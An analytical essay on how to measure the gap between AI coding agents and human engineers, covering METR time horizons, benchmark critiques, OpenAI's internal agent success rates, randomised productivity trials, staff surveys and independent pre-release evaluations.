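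Kinniment and colleagues also compared the models with skilled people on coding and optimisation tasks, and the models usually matched or beat the people. This comparison is more direct evidence about the gap than a horizon, which measures how long people need for the tasks an agent passes but not how the agent's results compare with theirs.

Most of the human times in the new suite are estimates, and a likely reason is that measuring them takes so much skilled work. Four attempts at a 27-hour task take 108 hours if everyone finishes, and 30 such tasks would take more than 3,200 hours.

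#### Work that needs judgement

Models did worse on tasks where success is harder to define. They failed to design evaluations that METR's staff could use, and they were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

An agent can time a program in seconds and try again, but someone designing an evaluation may not learn that the design was bad until somebody has run it and found the results uninformative, which can take weeks. This delay also makes it hard to use reinforcement learning to train models to design evaluations.

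METR has only a few tasks of this kind, and Newsroom America reports that METR's Matt Putz expects trends on them to remain hard to establish. The staff's grade for the newest models' designs, "borderline above the bar", can't be converted into hours. The doubling time of 3.6 months therefore applies to the largely software tasks used to estimate it, and judgement may not improve at the same rate. Companies have also measured much shorter horizons on their own internal work.

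### How agents can match people but trail expert patches

METR's optimisation result and GSO's can both be right, even though they seem to contradict each other, because they compare different agents with different people under different conditions. On GSO, the best agent of mid-2026 came within 5% of the expert's speed on only 44% of tasks.

METR compares agents with recruits who start without knowing the task, some of whom fail, while GSO compares them with successful patches by engineers who often knew the library well. An agent could beat most of the recruits and still fall short of most of those patches. People attempting METR's older research-engineering tasks also had only eight hours, whereas open-source developers had no set limit on how long they could think about a patch or how many versions they could try first.

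Feedback also helps the agents in METR's comparison, at least if the newer tasks resemble the older ones. In most of the older tasks, an agent could run the scoring program while working to see whether a change had helped. GSO gives agents less feedback, and PerfAgent's results suggest that more feedback would help them considerably.

METR's update includes models released several months after those with official GSO scores. At the current pace, time horizons more than double in four months.

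The more useful comparison depends on the decision. METR's is more relevant to choosing between an agent and a contractor who has never seen the program. GSO's is more relevant to whether an agent could do the performance work of NumPy's maintainers, which is still an open question for the models of autumn 2026.

### Scores plotted against time spent

A time horizon is calculated by scoring each attempt only as a pass or a failure. On optimisation tasks, evaluators can learn more by recording the best score so far at regular intervals and plotting it against the time spent, with one curve for people and another for agents. The curves cross at the time budget where one group overtakes the other.

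METR used this method in 2024 for RE-Bench, a set of seven research-engineering tasks in machine learning. A score of 0 meant no improvement on the starting code, and 1 meant matching a strong reference solution. With two hours per task, the best agents scored about four times as high as the human experts, but with eight hours the experts were narrowly ahead. With 32 hours in total, divided among several attempts, the experts scored about twice as high as the best agent. The agents made quick early progress but gained less from extra time than the experts did, so measuring at only one time budget would have been misleading.

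Newer models do much better on some RE-Bench tasks. METR later added five of the tasks to its time-horizon suite, where it scores each run as a pass or a failure. Alexander Barry's note on modelling assumptions for METR (2026) gives results for the four tasks that Claude Opus 4.5 did not already pass every time. Opus 4.5 passed them in 0%, 25%, 25% and 50% of runs. Claude Opus 4.6, released ten weeks later, passed them in 100%, 100%, 86% and 100%. Pass marks based on a day's work are therefore no longer hard for a strong agent to reach on these tasks, and testing whether people still overtake agents would probably require much longer human attempts.

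Those few tasks also raised the headline number a lot. The suite has 34 public tasks, including all five from RE-Bench. Leaving out the public tasks cut Opus 4.6's horizon from 12 hours to about 7, almost entirely because of RE-Bench. Training on the published tasks could have caused this, but Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them. Barry thinks the model is simply very good at optimisation. A company that wants help with optimisation should therefore expect more from this model than a company with other work, although the 12-hour estimate is the same for both.

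Curves of this kind can also compare how much two generations of models speed people up. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), Bravansky and Mahamud randomly assigned participants to use Claude Fable 5 or Claude Opus 4.6. Everyone had eight hours of active working time to speed up a script that fine-tunes a model. The Fable 5 group reached the other group's eight-hour result after about 4.4 hours, so the newer model made them about 1.8 times as fast. This was a pilot with a single task, and it measured people working with AI, so it doesn't show how either model compares with an expert.

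### Objections to human time as a scale

#### The people know little about the code

METR says its task times probably overstate how long an expert would take, because its recruits have much less context than professionals doing similar work. If a task takes recruits eight hours but would take the regular maintainer two, an agent that completes it saves the maintainer two hours.

The comparison between agent and recruit is still fair, because both start with the same information. Comparisons between models are also valid, provided that knowing the project saves a similar share of the time on short and long tasks. That may not be true, since a long task gives a recruit more opportunities to misunderstand the project but also more time to learn it.

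#### Failed human attempts don't count

Suppose two engineers finish a task in 2 and 4 hours, and a third gives up after 8. METR's method uses only the two successes, whose geometric mean is 2.8 hours. If the third engineer would have needed at least 8 hours, the geometric mean for all three is at least 4 hours. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) adds that rewarding people for speed also shortens the recorded times, but has no clear effect on the trend's slope.

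ErnestScribbler corrected the task times to account for failures. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* argues for a bigger change, which is to compare agents' success rates with people's on tasks of the same length. If only 40% of engineers finish a 16-hour task, an agent that succeeds 45% of the time outperforms them, even though the task is longer than the agent's 50% time horizon.

METR gives its human success rates little weight because the participants had poor incentives to complete long tasks. That is a good reason not to treat 40% as the limit of human ability. But the human success rate is too useful to leave out when measuring the gap between agents and people, and better incentives would make it more reliable.

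#### The times are noisy

Barry estimates that 80% of individual human times fall within a factor of three of the task's true length, and 80% of researchers' estimates within a factor of four. This noise tends to inflate the highest horizons, because the longest recorded times are more often overestimates than underestimates. An agent that completes a five-hour task recorded as fifteen hours gets credit for a fifteen-hour task.

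Correcting for this might lower the strongest models' 50% horizons by about 30%, but Barry can't rule out any reduction from zero to 60%. A 30% reduction would roughly cancel the 28–47% increase that ErnestScribbler found from counting failed human attempts, but both corrections are too uncertain to assume that they cancel out.

Better results on short tasks can also lower a model's fitted 50% horizon. When Barry changed every failure by Opus 4.6 on tasks under 15 minutes to a success, the model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon nearly doubled to more than two hours. A logistic curve predicts almost no failures on very easy tasks, so a few of them make the fitted slope shallower, which raises the estimate for long tasks. Using one slope for all models reduces this problem, and in Barry's tests it also best predicted results on unseen task families.

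#### Difficulty doesn't rise evenly with time

METR's curve assumes that every doubling of human time makes a task harder for a model by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian tested this assumption in October 2026 with METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 models. They estimated each task's difficulty from which models solved it, then fitted a curve that let the added difficulty per doubling vary with task length.

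Difficulty rose fairly steadily with task length over most of the range but was nearly flat from 2 to 30 minutes. A model that can do 3-minute tasks is therefore close to doing 30-minute ones. Going from 30 minutes to 5 hours takes a much larger improvement, although METR's chart shows both steps as tenfold increases.

One possible reason is that people spend many of those minutes reading and typing, which takes a model little time. Whatever the reason, a small improvement can move a model through almost four doublings in that range.

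When Nguyen and Fithian predicted results on task families they had held back, their estimates were better than the standard straight-line version's on all 12 measures. Most of the improvement was for models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, roughly the generation of GPT-4. The curves nearly coincided for the strongest models, so the flat stretch mainly affects how we interpret the early history.

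Difficulty could flatten out again among tasks longer than a day, and a straight-line fit would not reveal it. Publishing a plot of estimated difficulty against human working time with each new suite would let readers check.

Nguyen and Fithian also calculated a general ability score for each model without converting task difficulty into hours. After rescaling, these scores almost exactly reproduced METR's trend. METR's chart therefore seems to rank models well by ability, even where a horizon of "15 minutes" doesn't correspond exactly to 15 minutes of human work.

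#### The trend is firmer than the individual horizons

ErnestScribbler's November 2026 reanalysis varied how METR's method handles human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but individual horizons were much less stable. An error in task times as large as the usual spread between people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 27-hour horizon could be anywhere from 12 to 62 hours.

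If every task really takes twice as long as METR recorded, every model's time horizon is also twice as long, but the doubling time stays the same.

Errors that grow with task length are more serious. Suppose METR gave its harder tasks to better engineers, so that it recorded 4 hours for work that takes a typical engineer 8, but its times for 15-minute tasks were accurate. If models progressed from 15 minutes to a recorded 4 hours in 20 months, the chart would show four doublings, or one every 5 months. Measured in a typical engineer's working time, there would have been five, or one every 4 months. ErnestScribbler could not test for this bias and has asked METR for the data.

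METR's measurements are safer to cite for how fast agents are improving than for how many hours of an engineer's work they can replace.

### Comparing one generation with the next

To measure how much a new model has improved on an old one, an evaluator should run both on the same tasks. METR measured a horizon of 12 hours for Opus 4.6 in February and 27 hours for the best public models in November, but it used different task suites. The increase is little more than one doubling in nine months, whereas at METR's estimated pace the horizon would have grown to nearly 70 hours. The old suite may have overestimated Opus 4.6, or the new tasks may be harder than old tasks of the same length.

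Companies retire old models, so a rerun isn't always possible. The next best option is to compare old and new models on tasks that both attempted in the same form, though there may be fewer of these than expected. Time Horizon 1.1 kept 155 of the previous version's 170 tasks, but METR updated 53 of them, leaving about 102 unchanged. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) warns that the two versions also share some runs, so finding the same trend in both isn't an independent replication.

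Reports should give the harness and budget with every score. Running both generations in the same harness with the same limits shows what the new model contributes. Comparing what agents can do now with what they could do a year ago requires giving each model the best harness available at the time. The two comparisons can produce quite different results. An older model may also abandon a task after fewer tokens, so reports should state how much of its budget each model used.

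A benchmark also needs tasks that the best model usually fails. METR (2026) expanded its suite in January, increasing the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31. The upper end of Claude Opus 4.5's interval fell from 4.4 times its estimated horizon to 2.3 times. The extra tasks narrowed the intervals but did not make the hour figures much more reliable, because only five of the 31 tasks had measured human times.

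With a *β* of 0.6, a model succeeds 23% of the time on tasks four times as long as its horizon. For a model with a 27-hour horizon, those tasks would take a human more than 100 hours, and measuring human times for many of them is hardly practical. An evaluator with a smaller budget can look for shorter tasks that are hard for other reasons, such as work in compiled code, and report them separately. Some of these should stay private so that later models aren't trained on them.

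Repeated runs show whether failures are occasional or consistent. METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. If each attempt had an independent 50% chance of success on every task, three attempts would solve 87.5% of the tasks. If only the mixed third had those odds, three attempts would solve about 62.5%. Across all models and tasks in Nguyen and Fithian's data, a model's runs on a given task all had the same outcome 83% of the time, compared with about 60% if the curve's probabilities applied to each run independently. Retrying therefore helps less than a 50% success rate suggests, and someone who learns which tasks an agent always fails can give those to a person.

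The reasons for the remaining failures are just as useful. Suppose an old model fails 40 of 100 optimisation tasks, 30 because it never finds the bottleneck and 10 because its patch breaks something. The new model fails 25, with 5 missed bottlenecks and 20 patches that break something. The score rises by 15 points, but the new model breaks twice as many programs. A team that upgrades may no longer need to supply a profile with each request, but it will need better tests to catch the broken programs.

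## Measuring the gap in working engineering teams

In a benchmark, the task and the grading method are set in advance. Engineers on a working team often have to decide both as they work, drawing on years of context, and their mistakes hurt colleagues or customers. These conditions are hard to simulate, but records of how teams use agents capture them.

In working teams, evaluators don't control which tasks agents get. People give agents the jobs they expect them to do well, so the agents' success rate partly measures how people choose tasks.

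Suppose an agent succeeds at 80% of routine fixes and 20% of design tasks, and a team delegates 50 of each. The overall success rate is 50%. A better agent then succeeds at 90% of routine fixes and 40% of design tasks. The team trusts it more and delegates 20 routine fixes and 80 design tasks, so the overall success rate is still 50%. If the team had instead kept the old agent and learned to delegate 80 routine fixes and 20 design tasks, the overall success rate would have risen to 68% with no improvement in the agent.

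Reporting success separately for each kind of work solves part of this problem, because readers can then apply one fixed mix to both periods. With the original half-and-half mix, the better agent would score 65%. Fixing the mix doesn't correct for choices within a kind of work, such as an engineer keeping the worst design problems for herself.

### OpenAI's records of its own researchers

OpenAI has published unusually detailed figures on how its research staff use coding agents, in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) and a November follow-up with the same main title. The company uses an "agentic classifier", an AI agent that sorts the researchers' sessions, to judge whether the coding agents succeeded. It groups the tasks by the estimated time a person would need.

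The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) gives the main results from November.

| Estimated human time | Success in March 2026 | Success in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The figures for two-to-four-hour tasks count only work that the agent finished without anyone stepping in.

#### How much of the rise is better delegation

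OpenAI's mix of tasks changed over the period, so better models and better choices about what to delegate could both have raised the success rate. The difference in success rates between kinds of work gives a rough idea of how much the mix could matter. Udinmwen reports that agents succeeded on 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks on inference software. OpenAI's September report describes a notable increase between January and August in the use of agents to monitor runs, so part of the growth in agent use was in work that suits them.

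If researchers delegated only these two kinds of task, moving a tenth of the work from inference code to monitoring would raise overall success by about 5 points. Monitoring's share would have to grow by 43 points to produce the whole rise from 23% to 46%. A shift that large seems unlikely, so the agents probably improved. Researchers may also have become better at picking suitable tasks of each kind, and we can't tell from the published figures how much of the rise came from that and how much from a better model.

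#### Unclear outcomes and human help

In the September report, OpenAI left out tasks whose outcome was unclear. That is reasonable, but it can bias the result if researchers quietly abandon bad work. Suppose agents attempt 125 tasks, 100 of them have a clear outcome, and 46 of those succeed. The published rate would be 46%. The true rate could be anywhere from 37%, if all 25 unclear tasks failed, to 57%, if they all succeeded. Publishing the number of unclear tasks would let readers calculate this range.

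Counting only unaided work makes agents look less useful than they are. In the six months before the September report, a person intervened at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. An intervention could be a one-word answer to a sensible question or an hour spent redirecting the agent. A new employee who asks one question during a six-hour job hasn't failed at it. Measuring the minutes of human attention per finished task would be more informative than recording whether anyone intervened.

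The distinction also matters for interpreting OpenAI's announcement in September that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern". OpenAI defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. A system could meet this definition and still have a success rate of 35% on tasks of four to eight hours, because it may complete a long task with human guidance but fail most shorter ones without it.

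#### Activity, usefulness and judgement

The median researcher used more than $600 of agent time a day in mid-August and $2,400 in October, at the prices OpenAI charges customers. Agents ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day in October, up from 3.1 in August. These figures measure activity, so an agent that makes no progress adds as much to them as one that does.

Running time also can't be compared with a time horizon, as Anthropic explains in a passage that Ftrain quotes. A time horizon is based on how long tasks take people, while running time is how long the model runs before it stops or a user interrupts it. METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% chance of completing tasks that take people nearly five hours, yet only one in a thousand of Claude's uninterrupted turns in Claude Code lasted longer than about 42 minutes.

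Changes in what people ask of their colleagues are better evidence that agents are useful. Several OpenAI teams that held office hours to help researchers with broken experiments saw attendance fall in 2026, and one team stopped holding them. Posts in a main internal support channel also declined, and OpenAI knows of no other human-run channel where those questions went instead. The evidence is partly anecdotal, but agents already seem to replace some of the time experts spend troubleshooting.

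The agents do much less of the deciding about what to work on. High-level planning made up a minimal share of their output in the September data. In the November interviews, which The Rundown AI summarises, staff criticised the agents' research judgement and complained about "AI slop". OpenAI had sampled ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, and staff credited these to people, although they said Codex had helped produce key insights for training GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" that their advantage in ideas would last.

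The same staff value the agents highly. In a survey of 101 people, the median respondent would hypothetically give up 40% of their team's headcount in exchange for three months of access to frontier agents. This result is weak evidence of how close agents are to an expert, because an agent with poor judgement can still be valuable to someone who supplies the judgement.

### Why horizons at work look so short

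The writer Ramez Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that benchmarks greatly exaggerate the length of task that agents can handle in real research. He compares time horizons at 80% success. For benchmarks, he converts a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks, into a METR-style time horizon. For real work, he uses OpenAI's November data and Google's model card for Gemini 4 Argon.

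For matched models, Naam's benchmark horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. For the strongest models available on 1 September, the benchmark horizon is 26.7 hours, which is 133 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 177 times Google's. These ratios imply internal horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google.

Naam's explanation is that benchmark builders prefer tasks that a machine can mark as right or wrong, and so leave out the messier parts of real work. MirrorCode is an example of the clear-cut kind. According to METR, agents completed MirrorCode tasks that would take people weeks, including rebuilding a 16,000-line codebase. An agent rebuilding a program can check the original to learn most of what the new version should do, but a researcher's request for a better training method specifies very little about the result.

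#### A check with OpenAI's four percentages

The success rates in the table above are enough for a rough check. The midpoints of the two time ranges, on a scale of doublings, are about 2.8 and 5.7 hours. Fitting METR's S-shaped curve through both points for each month gives these horizons:

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

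Naam's estimate of 12 minutes for OpenAI's internal horizon looks reasonable because it is close to the October figure of 16 minutes. On METR's harder tasks, the best public models have a 50% horizon of up to 27 hours, which is 12 times OpenAI's 2.2 hours. At 80% success, the earlier estimate of 5.4 hours for such a model is about 20 times OpenAI's 16 minutes. The gap between benchmarks and work is large at either success rate, but larger at 80%.

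Naam also argues that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than benchmark trends would predict. This claim depends even more on the standard used. Between March and October, the 50% horizon in the table grew 2.6-fold, while the 80% horizon grew by only about 30%. The 50% growth amounts to one doubling every five months, somewhat slower than METR's doubling time of 3.6 months.

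Two points per month are very few for fitting a curve, and the 80% horizons are far shorter than the shortest tasks used to fit it. OpenAI's success rates on tasks of 10 to 30 minutes would be much better evidence of whether reliability has stalled.

#### Three objections

In his addendum, Naam responds to three objections: that some tasks are impossible, that the capabilities index may be the wrong measure, and that Anthropic may be far ahead of the companies he studied.

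Impossible tasks could explain much of the difference between agents' results on benchmarks and at work. Someone has normally completed a benchmark task, or an expert has at least judged it feasible, before an agent attempts it. At work, people sometimes ask for things that nobody could deliver, such as a code fix for a fault caused by a broken machine. Suppose an agent has a 50% horizon of 8 hours and an 80% horizon of 1.6 hours on feasible tasks. If 15% of the tasks at every length are impossible, the agent must succeed on 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. Its 80% horizon drops to about 20 minutes, and its 50% horizon to 5.3 hours. If more than 20% of the tasks at every length were impossible, even an agent that completed every feasible task would have no 80% horizon.

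This objection weakens the ratios of 33 and 41 considerably, though we don't know how many of the companies' tasks were impossible. Some failures on impossible tasks still count against the agent. A good engineer often notices that a request can't work and explains why, so an agent that spends hours on it instead has done worse.

The choice of index affects the larger ratios most. Naam's reconstruction gives the strongest models a horizon of 26.7 hours at 80% success, whereas METR's 27 hours is for 50% success. Replacing 26.7 hours with 5.4 lowers the ratio to OpenAI's internal horizon from 133 to 27. Naam's figures for matched models imply benchmark horizons of six to seven hours, which fit METR's direct measurements much better.

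The objection about Anthropic is harder to settle. Naam uses little of the company's data because it hasn't released comparable figures. Anthropic reports that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. "Led" means that Claude completed most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision. Claude supplied some of the ratings itself. There is no sound way to convert that share into a time horizon. But Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra top Epoch AI's index together, so Anthropic's public models seem unlikely to have a very large lead.

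The evidence supports a narrower version of Naam's claim. A model with a 27-hour benchmark horizon probably won't finish half of the three-day jobs that people give it at work. Based on OpenAI's figures, a better guess is that it will finish half of the two-hour jobs. The evidence that progress at work has nearly stopped is much weaker.

Neither version measures the gap between agents and experts. The estimated human time assumes that a person would finish the job, and the September report has no success rate for people given the same requests. A skilled colleague who got the same short message and couldn't ask questions would also fail some of the time.

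### Trials that assign AI at random

A randomised trial avoids the bias that arises when people choose which tasks to delegate to AI. In METR's 2025 trial, experienced open-source developers listed tasks in projects they knew well, and METR randomly chose whether they could use AI on each one. With the tools of early 2025, they took 19% longer when AI was allowed. Afterwards they believed AI had made them about 20% faster, which is a strong reason to distrust people's impressions of their own speed.

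The result is now out of date. METR reports that newer models speed developers up materially, but it considers the follow-up trial unreliable. Some developers declined to take part, or kept certain work out of the trial, because they expected AI to speed that work up and didn't want to risk having to do it by hand.

Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take two hours without AI. AI would cut five of them to one hour and make no difference to the others. If she enters all ten in a randomised trial, it should find that AI saves a quarter of the time. If she holds back the five that benefit, it should find no saving, however carefully the researchers randomise the rest.

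In February, METR (2026) warned that the study was probably missing the most active users of AI. It attributed the extra selection mainly to developers' expectations and warned that the problem would grow as those expectations rose. Lower pay probably contributed too, since participants received $50 an hour, down from $150 in the original trial. Some developers also told METR that they now attempt different tasks because agents are available, so the tasks listed for a trial no longer resemble their ordinary work.

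Timing a task has also become difficult because many developers run several agents at once. Suppose a developer starts three agents on three tasks at nine o'clock, divides her attention equally among them and finishes all three at noon. Each task took three hours of elapsed time but only one hour of her attention. If each would have taken two hours by hand, it took 50% longer by the first measure and half as long by the second. Researchers have to specify which measure a trial uses, and companies usually pay for hours of human attention.

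METR has also estimated time savings without running a trial. Amy Deng used 5,305 Claude Code transcripts from its technical staff to estimate an upper limit on the time agents save. The figure is an upper limit partly because people give agents tasks they would never have done by hand. If an agent takes five minutes to build a chart that would take a person two hours, it saves nearly two hours only if someone would otherwise have built the chart.

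### One task and two generations of model

METR's November 2026 pilot kept the task fixed, so nobody could hold work back or choose jobs that suited the AI. METR put the advantage of Claude Fable 5 over Claude Opus 4.6 at 1.8 times (8 hours divided by 4.4). It counted hours of active human work, which avoids the problem of agents running in parallel.

The 1.8 ratio compares how long the two groups took to reach the result that the Opus 4.6 group had after eight hours. The ratio can differ for other results, because the last few gains on an optimisation task usually take longest. If the Opus 4.6 group made almost no progress after its fifth hour, stopping the trial there would have left the target nearly the same but reduced the ratio to 5/4.4, or about 1.1. Publishing both groups' full progress curves shows whether the advantage is steady.

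The pilot's gain of 1.8 from one generation to the next doesn't measure the distance to an expert, because nobody in the pilot worked without an AI. The gain would be 1.8 whether a performance specialist working without AI needed two hours or thirty to reach the same result.

To measure the gap, the design would need two more groups, one of specialists working without AI and one of agents working alone with a set budget. Comparing them with the existing groups would then show whether a person and an agent do better together than either does alone. The evaluator would also need more than one task.

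The task probably favours the newer model, because recent models have improved a great deal at work they can check by running the code. A task where the participants first had to decide what to optimise might show a smaller gain.

### Staff surveys

AI companies also ask their own employees how much the models help. Heavy users of Claude Opus 4.5 at Anthropic reported a median gain of 2 times and a mean of more than 3, according to a comment by Hjalmar Wijk quoted in *wunan's shortform*. Wijk suspected that the numbers were inflated. The gap between the mean and the median suggests that a few people gave very high answers. For example, five answers of 1.2, 1.5, 2, 3 and 8 have a median of 2 and a mean of 3.1, but without the 8 the mean would fall to 1.9.

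Anthropic relied much more on a survey of its employees for Opus 4.6, because its formal tests could no longer rule out that the model had reached a higher risk level for autonomous research, according to thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6*. Anthropic thought the model might come close to doing a junior engineer's whole job with the right harness. That is a lower standard than doing a senior engineer's job, which also requires deciding which problem matters most and noticing when an easy explanation is wrong.

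Anthropic's survey covered 16 members of staff, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. Even if Anthropic had chosen them at random and all 16 had given the same answer, up to about a fifth of their colleagues could disagree. In a May review of the same risk report, METR (2026) concluded that the survey provided little evidence about the level of risk. It criticised the small sample, the coarse questions and their framing, and cited its own research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers.

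#### Speed and value

When people say how much faster they work, their answer can be ambiguous even if it is accurate. METR (2026) therefore surveyed 349 technical workers separately about speed, meaning the difference in how long tasks take, and about value, meaning what the worker, their team or their managers would find valuable. The workers reported a median gain in value of 1.4 to 2 times, but METR gives reasons to doubt that the true gain is that large.

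Gains in speed and value can differ when AI changes which tasks people do. METR distinguishes the gain on old tasks, the gain on new tasks and the gain in value. In an invented example, an engineer used to complete four two-hour tasks a day, each worth 1 point to the company. With AI, each task takes 1.6 hours, which leaves her 1.6 hours to build four dashboards at 24 minutes each. Each dashboard would have taken her four hours without AI and is worth only 0.3 points.

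The engineer works 1.25 times as fast on her old tasks and 10 times as fast on the dashboards. Her day's output would once have taken 24 hours instead of 8, so she could truthfully report that she works three times as fast. The value of her daily output has risen from 4 points to 5.2, or 1.3 times as much. If a survey doesn't specify which of these four measures to report, its responses will mix them.

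#### Counting code

Companies can measure code output without surveying anyone, but they still have to interpret it. Kwa, a METR researcher, has analysed what the growth in Anthropic's code output implies about researchers' real gains, and notes that others at METR disagree with his assumptions. One commenter on his analysis said that faster coding had let a team test more product ideas, but the share of good ideas stayed about the same.

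The discussion of Kwa's analysis includes a limiting case in which AI makes coding instantaneous for a researcher who spends half her time writing code and half on other work. If every project needs both in fixed proportions, she can complete only twice as many projects, so her useful code output can only double. A larger increase would mean that she has started writing code that wasn't worth the effort before, or that code has replaced some of the other work. In either case, a fivefold increase in code wouldn't mean five times as much research.

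### Outside checks on the companies' claims

METR tests some models before release and writes a summary for the developer's system card, the document that describes a model's abilities and risks. METR (2026) had access to Claude Opus 5.5 for ten business days and used five tasks. One was a restricted version of a public contest to train a small language model quickly, and another tested reasoning about conceptual arguments. METR wanted to judge whether the model would dramatically speed up research at Anthropic, so the summary is only indirect evidence about how the model compares with an individual engineer.

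METR (2026) found that Claude Mythos 5.2 was substantially better than Claude Fable 5.1 at tasks with checkable answers. It based this finding mainly on the training contest, along with a questionnaire and an interview with a researcher at Anthropic. METR thought the model probably could not fully automate AI research, but was uncertain. A model could fall well short of full automation and still outperform many engineers at most of their tasks.

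Hong (2026) made a more direct comparison in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, giving six models real tasks from Epoch AI's work. None met the standard that Epoch AI expects of an employee. The tasks came from one research organisation, so the result may not carry over to a software company, but any employer would recognise the standard. The comparison also covers models from late 2026, which most of the maintainer reviews and speed benchmarks don't.

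#### Interests and redactions

OpenAI and Anthropic sell coding agents, so high success rates at their own offices are good advertising. OpenAI had also announced its "research intern" goal a year before it reported reaching it. But under safety rules, a company that finds its model can replace an engineer may have to adopt more expensive safeguards, which gives it a reason to set a high standard for "replace". The same company could therefore overstate its agents' abilities in a productivity report and understate them in a system card.

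Outside evaluators reduce this problem but still partly depend on the company. METR worked on both Claude evaluations without pay and drafted the summaries, but Anthropic could review and edit the text before METR approved the final version.

Redactions limit what readers can check in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which drew on much more internal information than the system cards. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. It let METR publish its main conclusions about risk and disclose that there were redactions and where they mattered. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so readers have to trust METR's judgement as well as its honesty.

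One public finding from the assessment is that Anthropic's models improved on clearly defined benchmark tasks at 1.9 times the historical rate (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR thinks that help from AI probably explains most of the acceleration, but this was not a controlled experiment. The finding also reflects the pace of a whole company, which can rise because thousands of imperfect agents do useful work, even if none of them matches a good engineer.

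### Collecting better data in one's own team

A team that uses agents every day can avoid several of these problems without running a full trial.

1. Before anyone decides who will do a ticket, record the kind of work, the expected hours and what the engineer closest to the code thinks is the most important thing to fix. This makes it possible to tell later whether an agent solved a lesser problem.
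2. Pick one ticket in five at random and give it to an agent first, even if it looks unsuitable. Leave out tickets where a mistake could harm users, and report how many were left out.
3. Log the minutes people spend on instructions, answers, review and repairs.
4. Keep abandoned and unclear attempts in the total, under their own heading.
5. Give some of the same tickets to an engineer who hasn't seen the agent's work. Have a third person compare the two results without knowing which is which.
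6. Check each merged change again after a month, to see whether anyone has had to undo or rewrite it.

A success rate measured on fifty randomly chosen tickets has a 95% confidence interval of about 14 percentage points either way. That is too imprecise to rank two similar models, but precise enough to show whether an agent finishes most of the team's work or only the tasks people had been choosing for it.
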